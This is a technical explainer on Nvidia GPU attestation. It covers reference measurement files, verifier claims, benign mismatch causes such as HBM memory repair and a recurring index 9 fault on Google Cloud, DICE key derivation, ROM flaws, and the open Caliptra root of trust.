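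A certificate can also be on hold, a form of revocation that the issuer can reverse. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the status of each RIM and refers to the verifier's documentation for the meaning of "CERTHOLD". When a certificate is on hold, the verifier adds a warning to its claims. Its source code also has a setting named allow_hold_cert, which evidently lets the operator accept such a certificate. Two operators with the same GPU and firmware can therefore get different verdicts if their settings differ.

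### An exact definition and a worked example

Let rᵢ be the value that the GPU reports at index i. Let A be the set of indices that are active in either RIM, and for each i in A, let Gᵢ be the set of values that the active entry allows. Then:

mismatch at i ⇔ i ∈ A and rᵢ ∉ Gᵢ

The comparison fails if there is a mismatch at even one index in A, and succeeds otherwise.

Take four invented records, with hashes shortened to four characters:

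| Index | Active entry in | Allowed values | Reported value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | VBIOS RIM | 7c1e | 7c1e | Match |
| 8 | Driver RIM | 52a0 or e94b | e94b | Match with the second alternative |
| 12 | VBIOS RIM | 1f66 | b803 | Mismatch |
| 20 | Neither | None | 90d7 | No comparison |

This GPU fails because of index 12. It would still fail if it had reported 7c1e there, because 7c1e is allowed only at index 3. The value it reports at index 20 does not affect the result.

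### How the verifier reports the result

The verifier presents its findings as claims, which are named statements such as "the nonce matched: true". A relying party can write a policy that lists the claims it requires. These matter most for interpreting a mismatch:

| Claim, with Nvidia's prefix removed | What it records |
|---|---|
| measres | Whether the measurements match the reference values |
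| mismatch-measurement-records | The index and the two values for each mismatch |
| attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match | Whether the firmware identity in the certificate equals the one in the report |
| attestation-report-signature-verified | Whether the report's signature is valid |
| attestation-report-nonce-match | Whether the report contains the verifier's nonce |
| driver-rim-fetched and vbios-rim-fetched | Whether the verifier obtained the RIM |
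| overall-att-result | Whether attestation as a whole succeeded |

The firmware-identity claim is easy to confuse with the measres claim. The attestation key depends partly on firmware measurements, so its certificate belongs to a particular firmware state. The verifier checks that the firmware identity (FWID) in the certificate agrees with the report. Neither value comes from a RIM, so a match shows only that the certificate and the report are consistent with each other.

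*Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot* (lripoll96, 2026) gives the claims from a real failure on an H100 in Google's cloud. The firmware identity, the nonce and both RIM versions matched, and all the signatures were valid, but measres was "fail". The mismatch record gave index 9 and the source "Firmware". The expected value began with 4b3ed0f8 and the reported value with c80a9b62, and both were 48 bytes long.

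That record gives the operator the position and both hashes, but not the firmware or setting behind them. The label "firmware" narrows the search a little, because it probably means that the expected value came from the VBIOS RIM. Nvidia does not define the label in its list of claims, however.

The first version of the remote service gave the measres claim as "comparison-successful" or "comparison-fail", while later versions use "success" or "fail". A policy that expects the old words could reject a healthy GPU.

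Something like this seems to have happened to the H100 in the January 2024 log. Every measurement matched, but the user's policy rejected the result. The policy required the value "true" for a claim whose name ended in "index-conflict", whereas Nvidia's current list has one ending in "index-no-conflict". The name in the policy was probably outdated or mistaken. Attestation with Nvidia's remote service succeeded on the same machine.

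### Failures that are not measurement mismatches

An overall result of "false" can mean many things besides a mismatch. When Nvidia's remote service meets an error, it may return only an error code and an empty claim. Nvidia's troubleshooting guides distinguish these cases:

| Failure | What the verifier found | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked GPU certificate | Nvidia has withdrawn a certificate in the GPU's chain | Nvidia no longer trusts the device or one of the keys above it |
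| Wrong nonce | The report does not contain the number the verifier sent | A replayed report, or software that confused two requests |
| Bad report signature | The signature does not fit the report | Corruption, tampering, or a software bug in the device |
| Missing RIM | No file is available for the reported version | An unsupported version, or a network fault |
| Invalid RIM | The file has the wrong format or a bad signature | Corruption or tampering |
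| Revoked or held RIM certificate | Nvidia has withdrawn or suspended the reference file | Nvidia no longer approves that driver or VBIOS without reservation |
| Index conflict | Both RIMs have an active entry at one index | An error in the reference files |
| Measurement mismatch | An authentic report contains a value that the RIMs do not allow | Altered firmware, wrong settings, developer mode |

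A measurement mismatch is the only attestation failure that results from comparing hashes. The general edition of Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists incorrect settings, an altered device, altered software and harmful activity as possible causes, so even a mismatch does not by itself show tampering.

A verifier can tell where a change occurred by whether it finds a mismatch or a bad signature. If someone altered the firmware before the GPU measured it, and the altered version still started, an uncompromised GPU would sign the new hash. The verifier would then find a valid signature and a mismatch. If someone replaced that hash with the expected one on its way to the verifier, the signature check would fail.

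A missing RIM is usually a more ordinary problem. In the forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a would-be buyer pointed to a report that the RIM Service had no file for one of the H200's VBIOS versions. The service had a file for what looked like a newer version. A GPU with the older VBIOS would have failed attestation even if its firmware was unchanged from what Nvidia shipped.

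Attestation can also fail because a certificate has expired. In a sample result Intel published for two Blackwell GPUs, the GPU certificates last until the end of 9999, but those for the driver and VBIOS RIMs expire in late 2027. Unless Nvidia renews the RIM certificates, the same firmware will then start to fail even though its hashes haven't changed.

### Who can check the reference values

The signature on a RIM does not show that the values in it are right. To check them, an outsider would have to know what each index covers and then compute the hash independently.

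Nvidia's documentation does not make the first step possible for GPUs. The RIM entries have names like Measurement_9, which only repeat the index. The *RIM Introduction* gives six broad categories:

- Static hardware configuration
- Firmware and VBIOS
- The state of the hardware after initialization
- Runtime states and configurations
- Microcode loaded by the driver
- Signed data in Nvidia's own format

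It does not assign an index to any of these categories. When lripoll96 reported the mismatch at index 9, they asked what that index corresponds to and whether any documentation explains the indices. Nvidia's RIM guides do not explain them.

In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying the GPU. The reply listed what the GPU measures but did not explain how to compute the hashes.

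The security company CENSUS, in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), identifies the directory on the VM's disk where the driver keeps its GPU firmware, so anyone can hash a file there. But the file is a container with several sections, and an outsider does not know which bytes the GPU measures, in what order it combines them, or whether it adds a setting or a fuse value. A hash of the whole file that differs from the value in the RIM would therefore not prove a firmware mismatch.

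CENSUS had more success with the CPU side of the same kind of machine. The company built its own VM image from a public release of Ubuntu Linux, calculated the measurements it expected, and compared them with those that the Intel processor reported. At least one of the boot registers matched exactly. CENSUS could also use a Google tool to reproduce the measurement of the VM's start-up firmware, although part of its source code is not public. The company relied on Nvidia's remote service to check the GPU's measurements.

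Customers can rebuild part of the VM's software and confirm its measurement themselves, but for the GPU they can confirm only that a measurement equals a number Nvidia has signed. That is enough for a customer who trusts Nvidia but not the cloud operator, though not for a government or an AI lab that wants to check Nvidia's own firmware.

Nvidia's RIM guides give no reason for leaving out the meaning of each index. The company might want to protect its designs or avoid showing attackers what it measures, but that is speculation. It discloses more about some other products. For its ConnectX-8 network cards, Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* has a table with a column for what each index measures.

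Outsiders can still learn a little from the RIM files. They can compare the files for successive driver versions to find which indices change. Two customers can also compare the files they received for the same version, which would expose an attempt to give one of them special reference values.

Nvidia announced that its attestation services, including the RIM Service, would require an API key from 15 August 2025, which makes access to the files less anonymous. According to the privacy notice in the *RIM Introduction*, the company collects IP addresses and information that uniquely identifies each GPU to provide attestation. An operator that wants to keep its hardware secret from Nvidia therefore has a reason to store RIM files locally. The local verifier can read these copies, and their signatures still protect them from alteration.

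The undocumented indices also make non-malicious faults harder to diagnose. Both a repair to a GPU's memory and an attack on its firmware can change its measurements. An operator who sees only that Measurement_9 does not match may need Nvidia's help to tell which happened.

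## Mismatches caused by repairs and faults

In two documented mismatches, Nvidia GPUs failed attestation although nobody suspected an attack. Nvidia traced one to a memory repair that permanently changes the GPU. The other is a fault at measurement index 9 in Google Cloud, and neither Google nor Nvidia has published its cause. In both cases the operator sees an authentic report with a wrong hash, which altered firmware could also produce.

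### Memory repair on Hopper GPUs

Hopper GPUs such as the H100 use HBM3, a high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the processor. The GPU reaches this memory through many separate channels, and a fault in one can make an otherwise healthy GPU unreliable. Nvidia wanted fewer customers to return such GPUs, so it added a repair to the diagnostics that run before a return. The repair programs fuses that permanently disable the faulty channels, after which the GPU works normally.

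According to Nvidia's *SecureAI Attestation Advisory*, the repair also changes hardware measurements that the verifier compares. That fits the reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, which listed fuses among the things a GPU measures. Drivers before r550.127.05 do not recognize the new values as legitimate, so a repaired GPU fails with a measurement mismatch. Nvidia lists five affected versions:

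- 550.54.14
- 550.54.15
- 550.90.07
- 550.90.12
- 550.113

The advisory is slightly inconsistent about its scope. The range in its title ends at r550.90.12, which leaves out 550.113. Its text refers to all drivers before r550.127.05, which would include the 535 series, but the list contains only 550 drivers. An operator with a repaired GPU and a 535 driver would be wise to assume that the problem affects that driver too.

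Nvidia states that failures resulting from the repair "are not a security vulnerability". That is reasonable if the repair is known to have caused the failure, but operators have difficulty finding out whether it did. Nvidia says only that a failure on a Hopper GPU might have this cause. It still suggests that operators refer their security teams to the advisory to confirm that the failures are harmless, although a general notice can't establish the cause of a particular GPU's failure. A service record would be much better evidence if it showed that someone ran the repair on that GPU between its last matching report and its first mismatch.

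### How an update makes a changed GPU acceptable

The repair remains after an upgrade to r550.127.05 because fuses cannot be reset. The GPU now passes attestation because the new driver comes with new firmware and a new RIM, which can change both the GPU's measurements and the values the verifier expects. Nvidia says only that the newer driver "correctly handles" repaired GPUs, so it is unclear which of these changes resolves the mismatch.

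Nvidia may have added the hashes of repaired GPUs as further allowed values. Nvidia's RIM format allows such alternatives, but the list could get long. Suppose a GPU has 80 memory channels and one measurement is a hash of the full pattern of enabled channels. There is one pattern with every channel on, 80 with one off, and 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 with two off. A RIM that allowed for up to two dead channels would need 1 + 80 + 3,160 = 3,241 values at that index. This would be clumsy but fairly safe, since an attacker would still have to produce one of those exact hashes.

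Nvidia could also have marked the entry inactive, so that the verifier no longer compares it, or left the repair fuses out of what the new firmware hashes. Either change would be simpler than a long list, but the verifier would check less. If the same measurement also recorded some other setting, marking the entry inactive would make the verifier miss changes to that setting too.

Nvidia's advice to upgrade suggests that the firmware changed too. If repaired GPUs had needed only longer lists, Nvidia could in principle have reissued the RIMs for the five old drivers, and customers would not have had to upgrade. This is weak evidence, though, because Nvidia generates RIMs as part of its builds and may prefer not to revise them later.

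### Telling a repair from altered firmware

The upgrade is a good remedy, but if the mismatch disappears afterwards, that doesn't prove the memory repair caused it. The upgrade replaces the firmware images that the driver loads onto the GPU, so it would also remove a mismatch caused by someone altering one of those images.

Reinstalling a clean copy of the same driver version is more informative than upgrading. Reinstallation doesn't affect the fuses, so a repaired GPU should fail again at the same index with the same reported value. If an altered file on the disk caused the mismatch, the GPU should now pass. Altered VBIOS firmware in the board's flash would survive the reinstallation and would normally still cause a mismatch after an upgrade. These predictions follow from where each item is stored and assume that the GPU's measuring code reports accurately. Nvidia has not published such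 a test procedure.

An operator could also compare the failing GPU with others that have had the repair, but Nvidia does not state which index the repair affects.

Nvidia's general advice for a mismatch is a poor fit for a repaired GPU on an old driver, which fails verification every time. Nvidia tells users to reset the device, reload the driver and repeat the verification, and to stop using the device if the mismatch remains. In the guide for its Python software, Nvidia also advises finding a replacement that passes. An operator who followed these steps without knowing about the advisory would discard a GPU that Nvidia had repaired to avoid replacing it.

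### Automatic repairs on Blackwell

Some Blackwell GPUs can replace failing memory channels without a technician. Nvidia's *RAS Repair* describes how the GPU swaps a failing channel, or a failing slice of its L2 cache, for a spare. The GPU first tries to remap individual bad rows of memory to spare rows. According to Nvidia's *RMA Policy*, a third remapping attempt in the same memory bank triggers a channel repair if a spare channel is available. The swap takes effect only after a reboot.

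Nvidia does not say whether these repairs alter any measurement, and the Hopper advisory does not settle the question because it concerns a different repair on a different GPU generation. If the repairs do alter a measurement and the RIM does not allow for the change, a Blackwell GPU could pass attestation and then fail it after a routine reboot, even though nobody had serviced it. An Xid 160 message in the driver's log would be a clue to the cause, because the driver records it when it marks a channel or cache slice for repair.

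### The recurring mismatch at index 9

The H100 failure that lripoll96 reported in 2026, with a wrong hash at index 9 and every signature valid, was still a known issue on Google Cloud in December 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, GPU attestation "might fail" with a mismatched record at index 9, and Google is working with Nvidia on a fix. In the meantime, Google tells customers to stop the confidential VM completely and start it again, because rebooting from inside the VM doesn't help.

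Google does not give a cause, name the affected GPU models, or say how often the fault occurs. Its release notes for confidential VMs listed neither the fault nor a fix up to late June 2026. They list confidential VMs with an H100 as generally available since July 2025, so paying customers were exposed to the fault.

The difference between the two kinds of restart is the best public evidence about the cause. When a customer reboots from inside the VM, the operating system and driver restart, and the driver sends its firmware images to the GPU again. Google explains in *Suspend, stop, or reset Compute Engine instances* that a stopped VM keeps its disks but not its attached GPU. When the customer starts the VM again, Google has to attach a GPU, which may not be the same one. Google could also have reset the GPU or cut its power in between.

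These facts make some causes much more plausible than others:

| Possible cause | After a guest reboot | After a full stop and start | Fit with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware file on the VM's disk | Remains | Remains | Poor |
| Temporary error in the VM's own memory | Clears | Clears | Poor |
| Temporary state inside the GPU | Can remain | Clears if the GPU resets fully | Good |
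| Setting that the host applies before the VM starts | Can remain | The host can apply it again | Good |
| Permanent change to one GPU | Remains | Clears only if the VM gets another GPU | Good only with a different GPU |
| Malicious code in the GPU's temporary memory | Can remain | Clears if the GPU resets fully | Good |

The table rules out very few causes inside the GPU. It makes an altered driver file an unlikely cause, because the disk supplies the same file after both kinds of restart. It also makes a temporary software error in the VM unlikely, because an ordinary reboot should clear it.

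An incomplete reset would be one harmless explanation. Gu and colleagues describe a soft reset of the GPU that deletes session keys and wipes memory, but it may not clear everything that a power cut would. Suppose a guest reboot made the GPU measure some firmware again without first setting the stored value back to zero. In the toy hash used earlier, firmware 41 gives 0041 on a clean start, which leaves a remainder of 41. Adding the same firmware again gives 4141, which leaves a remainder of 67. The value no longer matches, even though the firmware hasn't changed.

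This explanation is a conjecture, but a customer could test it. If it is correct, a third pass would turn 6741 into 48, and the reported value should change with every further reboot. If the GPU reports the same wrong value each time, the explanation is probably wrong.

Customers can also compare the device identity certificates from before and after the restart to find out whether they received a different GPU. If the certificate is the same and the mismatch has gone, a permanent change to the GPU cannot be the cause. If the certificate is different, the first GPU may still have the problem, and Google may have assigned that GPU to someone else.

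The physical host's name is a less reliable guide. A host can contain several GPUs, so a VM might get a new GPU without moving. According to Google's list of *known issues*, a VM's metadata can also show the previous host's details after a host error moves it to another machine.

A customer has to collect the evidence before applying the workaround, because once the VM stops, its memory is lost and the customer may never get the same GPU again. Google's instructions for its attestation tool explain how to save the GPU's evidence to a file and verify it later. Google does not support suspending a VM with a GPU attached, so the customer cannot preserve the machine for an investigator that way.

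### How the two cases differ

The memory-repair mismatch has a published cause and affects individual GPUs. Each repaired GPU keeps its new measurement permanently, and the remedy is a driver that accounts for it. The index 9 fault clears, but lripoll96 described it as recurring. It is not known how many VMs are affected, or whether the fault is tied to particular GPUs, particular hosts or neither.

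Following Nvidia's advice to reset and try again therefore removes a repaired GPU from service, even though Nvidia can explain its condition. The same advice returns a GPU with the index 9 fault to service after a sufficiently thorough restart, without the customer learning why it failed.

The index 9 mismatch is still more likely to be a fault than an attack. Google considers it common enough to warn all its customers, two companies are working on a fix, and an attacker who had altered firmware would have little reason to cause the same mismatch for many unrelated customers. This reasoning applies to the typical case, but it doesn't show that every mismatch at index 9 has the same cause.

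### Other harmless failures

Developer mode is another documented cause of a mismatch. Nvidia (2025) warns in its release notes for the 580 software series that a GPU started in this mode already has its "ready" setting switched on. It can therefore accept work before anyone has attested it. Attestation of a GPU in developer mode correctly fails, because the open performance counters weaken protection even if whoever left the GPU in this mode meant no harm. The operator should restart the GPU in production mode rather than excuse the mismatch.

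Attestation can also fail harmlessly before any hashes are compared. In October 2025, Google reported that a firmware update had changed the format of attestation reports from AMD processors. The CPUs were working properly, but customers' software written for version 3 of the format could fail to read version 4 reports. Google told users of one common library to upgrade it.

Ordinary servers have similar trouble with updates. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites an experiment with Keylime, an open-source attestation system, and the Linux feature that measures files as the machine uses them. Unexpected operating system updates caused attestation failures on machines that nobody had attacked. The same researchers also found five weaknesses that let an attacker avoid detection, so false alarms do not show that a system is strict enough to catch real attacks.

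Measuring less can reduce false alarms. Google does this in the virtual TPM, a software version of a TPM, that it gives each confidential VM. According to *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, the first register leaves out the complete firmware file, contrary to the usual specification. Google starts every VM with its latest virtual firmware, so including the file would disrupt verification whenever the firmware changed. However, a customer who relies on that register alone cannot detect every change to the firmware.

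Neither Nvidia nor Google has published a failure rate for a fleet of GPUs. Nvidia says that "certain" Hopper GPUs have had the memory repair, but not how many. Google could collect better figures from its own machines, and Nvidia from the reports that customers send to its remote service. A count of mismatches by index, driver version and eventual cause would be especially useful, because the significance of a new mismatch depends partly on how often healthy GPUs produce one.

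### What an attacker could gain from an ignored failure

Restarting after an index 9 failure is fairly safe if the key server releases the model only after a matching report. The new report reflects the GPU's state after the restart, so the earlier failure does not make it less reliable. The restart can't protect data that the GPU handled before the failure was detected. A customer who attests a GPU only once a week, for example, could not tell from the restart whether the GPU had been in the wrong state for an hour or six days.

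The danger grows when an operator relaxes the policy to avoid repeated restarts. The crudest way is to stop requiring the measres claim. The policy then accepts a mismatch at any index, not only at index 9, and attestation proves little more than that a genuine GPU signed the report.

A more careful operator could read the individual mismatch records and excuse only index 9, which removes 9 from A, the set of compared indices. An attacker could then change anything that affects only that measurement without failing attestation. Since Nvidia does not publish what index 9 covers, the operator cannot judge how much protection the exception removes.

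The narrowest exception is to add one value, such as the hash beginning c80a9b62 that lripoll96 recorded, to G₉, the set of values allowed at index 9. Other altered firmware would still cause a mismatch. But the exception works only if the fault always produces the same value. Accepting that value also means approving a state that nobody outside Nvidia can identify and that Nvidia has not said is safe.

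An ignored mismatch does not by itself let an attacker run modified firmware, because the attacker still has to get past secure boot's signature checks. But if an attacker has bypassed those checks, the mismatch may be the only remaining sign of it, and an exception does the most damage in that case.

An attacker who controls the host may also be able to encourage operators to make exceptions. Gu and colleagues leave denial of service out of their threat model because such an attacker can interrupt the GPU's work at will. The same attacker could make attestation fail repeatedly, for instance by starting GPUs in developer mode, until the customer regards the failures as a nuisance. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this, but because it is possible, a long run of apparently harmless failures does not prove that the next one is harmless.

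Operators can remove an exception for the memory repair as soon as they upgrade the driver. They have no clear date for removing the exception for index 9, because Google still offered only the workaround in December 2026.

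## Why the code that takes the measurements can be believed

Relying on a matching report first requires assuming that the measuring code hashes the firmware that actually starts and records that hash. Malicious measuring code could hash a clean copy of the firmware and then start a different copy, or skip the hashing and store the published reference value. In either case, the GPU would sign the result as usual.

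### Where the regress ends

Measuring the measuring code requires other code, which could also report false measurements. Adding more layers doesn't solve this, because nothing measures the first code in the chain.

Chip designers stop the regress with a boot ROM, code built into the chip's circuits that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. Every chip of a given revision has the same ROM, so reviewers can check once for all of them whether the maker got the code right, if the maker lets them read it. Firmware in flash can be rewritten, so a verifier needs to know what each particular chip is running today.

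A remote verifier also needs evidence that the ROM took the measurements, because any program can produce 48 bytes that look like a hash. The chip therefore holds a secret, normally in fuses, that only the measuring code can read. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a standard way of using that secret to tie a device's keys to its firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines it for devices without a TPM.

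Besides a DICE in ROM, the standard allows one that the maker can update through a secure process, which might suit a complex chip better. However, nothing measures the DICE itself, and an update to it normally leaves the device's derived identity unchanged, so customers have to trust the update process. On such a chip, the maker, or someone who had stolen the maker's update key, could replace the measuring code without any visible change in the reports.

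### How DICE turns firmware into a key

DICE starts from the Unique Device Secret (UDS), a random value that differs from chip to chip. From this it computes a second secret, the Compound Device Identifier (CDI), which also depends on the first stage of firmware. The steps at each reset are:

1. The chip starts the DICE, which has exclusive access to the UDS.
2. The DICE hashes the first stage. It may also include hardware settings that affect how that stage runs.
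3. It combines the UDS and the hash into the CDI.
4. It erases any working copies of the UDS and locks access to it until the next reset.
5. It starts the first stage and gives it the CDI.

The usual formula for step 3 is:

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(first stage))

H is a hash function, and HMAC is a standard way of hashing a message together with a secret key, here the UDS. The standard also permits a plain hash, H(UDS ∥ H(first stage)), though this gives only about half as many bits of security for the same hash function. Neither formula can be reversed, so the first stage can't recover the UDS from its CDI.

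Later stages repeat the process. As Mihalcea explains in an introduction to DICE, each layer's credentials derive recursively from the UDS:

next secret = HMAC(current secret, H(next stage))

Each stage can then use its secret as the seed for a key pair. The same seed always produces the same pair, so the chip doesn't need to store the private key while it is off.

The toy hash used earlier, the remainder after division by 97, can show what happens when someone alters the first stage. Let the UDS be 23, the first stage 5120 and the second stage 58. The hash of 5120 is 76. Joining 23 and 76 gives 2376, which leaves 48, and this is the CDI. The second stage's hash is 58, so its secret is the remainder of 4858, which is 8. Now suppose an attacker changes the first stage to 5190:

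| Case | UDS | Hash of first stage | CDI | Second stage's secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original firmware | 23 | 76 | 48 | 08 |
| Altered first stage | 23 | 49 | 21 | 24 |
| Original firmware on another chip | 64 | 76 | 74 | 86 |

The second stage's secret has changed from 08 to 24 although its own code is the same, because each secret depends on all the code before it. To pass as the original, the altered first stage would need the CDI 48. It can't compute that number without the UDS, which the chip locked before starting it. (With two-digit numbers an attacker could just try all hundred possibilities, but a real secret is far too long for that.)

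Debugging has a similar effect. While a debug port is active, the chip must block every read of the UDS, even by the DICE, or return an unrelated value such as all zeros. A chip that starts in debug mode therefore can't derive its normal keys.

### What an altered first stage can still lie about

A verifier that has never seen the old key learns little from a new one. The measuring code can therefore also sign a certificate stating that the new public key belongs to a chip that started a first stage with a particular hash, called the firmware identity (FWID).

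An altered first stage can put any measurements in the report. But the certificate for its key contains its true hash, and it can't sign a different certificate because it doesn't hold the ROM's key. A stage can therefore misreport the code that runs after it, but it can't change its own certified hash. So a verifier has to accept the first stage's FWID before it can trust that stage's measurement of the second.

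The protection fails if replaceable firmware holds the key that signs the certificate. Graphcore's experimental confidential-computing design for its IPU, an AI processor, had this weakness because its replaceable second bootloader used the card's permanent identity key to sign a certificate about itself. A malicious bootloader could have put another version's hash in that certificate. Graphcore relied on secure boot to keep such a bootloader from running. It also designed a stronger version in which the unchangeable first bootloader signs the certificate and erases the identity key before the second one starts. Graphcore left this out of the prototype to keep the first bootloader simple.

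It isn't certain which arrangement the H100 has. Gu and colleagues link its device identity certificate to the GSP's boot ROM, which suggests that unchangeable code certifies the attestation key, but they couldn't observe this inside the chip. If replaceable firmware can use the identity key, a compromised version of that firmware could certify a false FWID.

### Firmware identity in Nvidia's certificates

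Nvidia explains FWIDs more fully for its network devices than for its GPUs. It says the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, generates two certificates during boot. One contains FWID-0, a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware. The other contains FWID-1, a hash of the runtime firmware, along with the key that verifies the card's measurements.

On the ConnectX-8, the FWIDs also appear among the measurements. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the value at index 15 is FWID-0 and should equal the FWID-0 in the certificate. Changing that card's first stage should therefore change both the hash in the certificate and the measurement at index 15. If the card derives its keys as DICE prescribes, the attestation key changes as well.

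The H100 seems to work on the same principle, since its attestation key depends on a fused secret and certain firmware measurements. Nvidia doesn't state which firmware the GPU's FWID covers. If it covers the GSP's first-stage image, altering that image would change the GPU's attestation key even if the image's measurement were missing from the report.

How a verifier reports an FWID mismatch depends on the software version. In version 2.0 of Nvidia's GPU claims, a single claim covers the certificate chain, its revocation status and the FWID comparison, so an operator could easily mistake a firmware problem for a faulty certificate. Version 3.0 has a separate claim for the FWID comparison.

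This comparison doesn't involve the RIMs, so it would miss an altered first stage that an uncompromised ROM had measured. The certificate and the report would both contain the new FWID. A mismatch between the two FWIDs suggests that the certificate and the report describe different firmware states, or that one of them is corrupted.

Operators could learn more from the FWID if they saved it after every successful attestation. Unlike the key, the FWID shouldn't depend on the chip's secret, so two H100s with the same early firmware and settings should have the same FWID. If the FWID is the same before and after the recurring mismatch at index 9 appears, the cause probably lies outside the code that the FWID covers. The claims that lripoll96 posted don't show whether the FWID changed, because they record only that its two copies agreed, not their value.

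### A flaw in the first signed stage

Genuine firmware can also record false measurements if it has a flaw. Suppose version 1 of a first stage has a flaw that lets an attacker take control as soon as it starts. The ROM hashes version 1 correctly and certifies its FWID. The attacker's code then holds that stage's secret and can record the published hash for every later stage, regardless of what runs. The only sign of a problem in the attestation report is that the first stage is version 1.

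Updating to version 2 can repair this, because the ROM derives a new secret for version 2 that the attacker can't compute from the old one. The Trusted Computing Group suggests such an update to make a leaked CDI obsolete, and notes that the new identity may need a new certificate. Verifiers also have to stop accepting version 1. Otherwise, an attacker who copied its secret could keep signing reports as version 1 from any computer, even after the chip had moved to version 2.

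### A flaw in the ROM

A ROM flaw can be much worse. Oxide, which builds ordinary servers, had chosen NXP's LPC55S69 microcontroller as the root of trust for its product. Abbott (2022), in *Another vulnerability in the LPC55S69 ROM*, reports that Oxide found a flaw in the ROM's update code. An attacker who could reach that code could run unsigned software on the chip and copy out its UDS.

An attacker who has the UDS no longer needs the chip. In the toy example, someone who knows 23 can take the published hash 76 and work out 48 and then 08 on a laptop. The same calculation with a real UDS gives the private key that belongs to the approved firmware. The attacker can then sign any list of measurements, with a fresh nonce and the chip's genuine certificates, and the verifier finds the right FWID and no mismatch.

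Abbott notes that the flaw didn't by itself let an attacker's code survive a restart, and that a chip with secure boot fully configured would detect altered code in flash the next time it started. This protects the chip's own firmware, but it doesn't protect a verifier from forged reports signed with a stolen key.

Oxide reported the flaw to NXP in December 2021. Two months later, NXP confirmed that fixing it required a new ROM and therefore new chips. Owners of existing chips could only avoid the features that ran the flawed code. Oxide had already found one other security problem in this chip, and NXP had said that the ROM had been reviewed for vulnerabilities. Abbott concludes that makers should let customers read ROM code. The case shows that unchangeable code can be wrong and that a private review can miss a serious flaw, though a single case can't show how common such flaws are.

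### What revocation and new keys can repair

The value of a repair depends on which secret the attacker obtained:

| What the attacker has | What helps | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The secret of one firmware version | Fixed firmware, a new certificate, and verifiers that refuse the old version | Verifiers that still accept the old version |
| The UDS of one chip | Revoking that chip's certificate | Verifiers that don't check for revocation |
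| A method of extracting the UDS from any chip with the same ROM | New chips with a corrected ROM | Existing chips that the attacker can reach |

Once an attacker knows the UDS, neither new firmware nor a new certificate for the resulting key helps, because the attacker can derive that key by putting the new firmware's hash into the same formula.

Revocation stops verifiers from trusting the stolen key, but the chip can no longer attest. The maker also has to know which chip to revoke, and a forged report doesn't show that someone has copied the secret. Nvidia could revoke the identity of a single GPU or, presumably, the certificate for a whole model. If a ROM flaw affected every GPU of one model, Nvidia would have to choose between cutting off many uncompromised GPUs and leaving verifiers open to forged reports. Nvidia's claims include a field for the revocation reason, which would let customers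 distinguish a compromised key from an administrative change if Nvidia filled it in precisely.

### Caliptra's open measuring code

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into processors and other data-center chips. It began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center designs. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for version 2.1, calls for chip makers to adopt the hardware design and firmware without modification.

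Anyone can therefore read the code that nothing else measures. NCC Group (2023), a security company, reviewed Caliptra's ROM, first stage and runtime firmware for Microsoft, partly to look for attacks on the DICE process and on the measurement of other firmware. A CHIPS Alliance presentation (2025) describes the hardware design, ROM and firmware as audited. This is better evidence that the measuring code can be trusted than Nvidia offers for its GPUs. A customer still has to trust that the factory built the published design into the chip.

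Caliptra also prevents its own ROM from reading the UDS. The fuses hold an encrypted seed, which the hardware decrypts at a cold boot, uses to derive keys, and then clears. The ROM can have the hardware use a key but can't read it. If this works as intended, an attacker who took over the ROM might misuse the chip's identity while in control, but would find it harder to extract the secret than in the LPC55S69 case.

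The certificate for the first stage contains two FWIDs. The first is a hash of the first stage, and the second is a hash of security settings, including whether debugging is locked and whether anti-rollback, the protection against old firmware, is on. Anti-rollback uses a counter in fuses, and Caliptra refuses firmware with a security version number below the counter even if its signature is valid. Each counter must be able to reach at least 64. Makers can turn anti-rollback off permanently, but doing so changes the second FWID.

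### Recovering from a stolen device secret

Caliptra offers a partial remedy for a stolen UDS. An owner can burn fresh random bits into two sets of fuses, each holding 16 bytes. After the next reset, the chip derives a new identity key from both the UDS and those bits. An attacker who copied the UDS in the factory can't derive the new key without the bits.

The chip uses its factory identity to certify the new key, but an attacker with the stolen UDS could do the same for a false key and register that instead. CHIPS Alliance therefore expects owners to register chips through a process that a remote attacker can't intercept, and afterwards to accept only the registered key. The remedy doesn't help if someone reads the fuses later, for example while the chip is away for repair. An owner can also use each of the two sets of fuses only once, so a second-hand buyer may find both already used.

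### Separate records of current and past firmware

Caliptra can replace its firmware without restarting the machine, and an ordinary report doesn't show which versions ran before the current one. Suppose one chip goes directly from version A to C, while another goes from A to B and then to C. If B turns out to have a serious flaw, the second chip may still be in a bad state that B left behind, but both chips report version C.

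Caliptra keeps two sets of registers to deal with this. One records the firmware running now, and the other extends a running hash with every version since the last cold boot. In the toy hash, let A be 41, B be 58 and C be 70:

| Update path | Current record | Cumulative record |
|---|---|---|
| A → C | 70 | 96 |
| A → B → C | 70 | 31 |

As with a TPM, the verifier checks a log of the updates against the cumulative record, so the log doesn't need separate protection. Malicious code in version B could have changed other measurements that Caliptra stores in ordinary memory, but it could not have removed its own hash from the cumulative register. The verifier can therefore trust C's report of whether B ran, as long as it trusts C and the code that starts C.

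In its passive mode, Caliptra measures its own firmware but relies on the rest of the chip to send hashes of everything else. A customer therefore still has to trust the chip maker's own ROM and early firmware to send correct hashes, even though Caliptra, which signs them, is open source. CHIPS Alliance lists manipulated hashes from the chip as a threat but gives no countermeasure in that entry. In the newer subsystem mode, Caliptra authorizes the chip's other firmware itself.

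Caliptra's ROM can hold at most eight measurements before Caliptra's own firmware starts. If the chip sends more, Caliptra must disable attestation until the next cold reset, so that a verifier doesn't receive an incomplete list.

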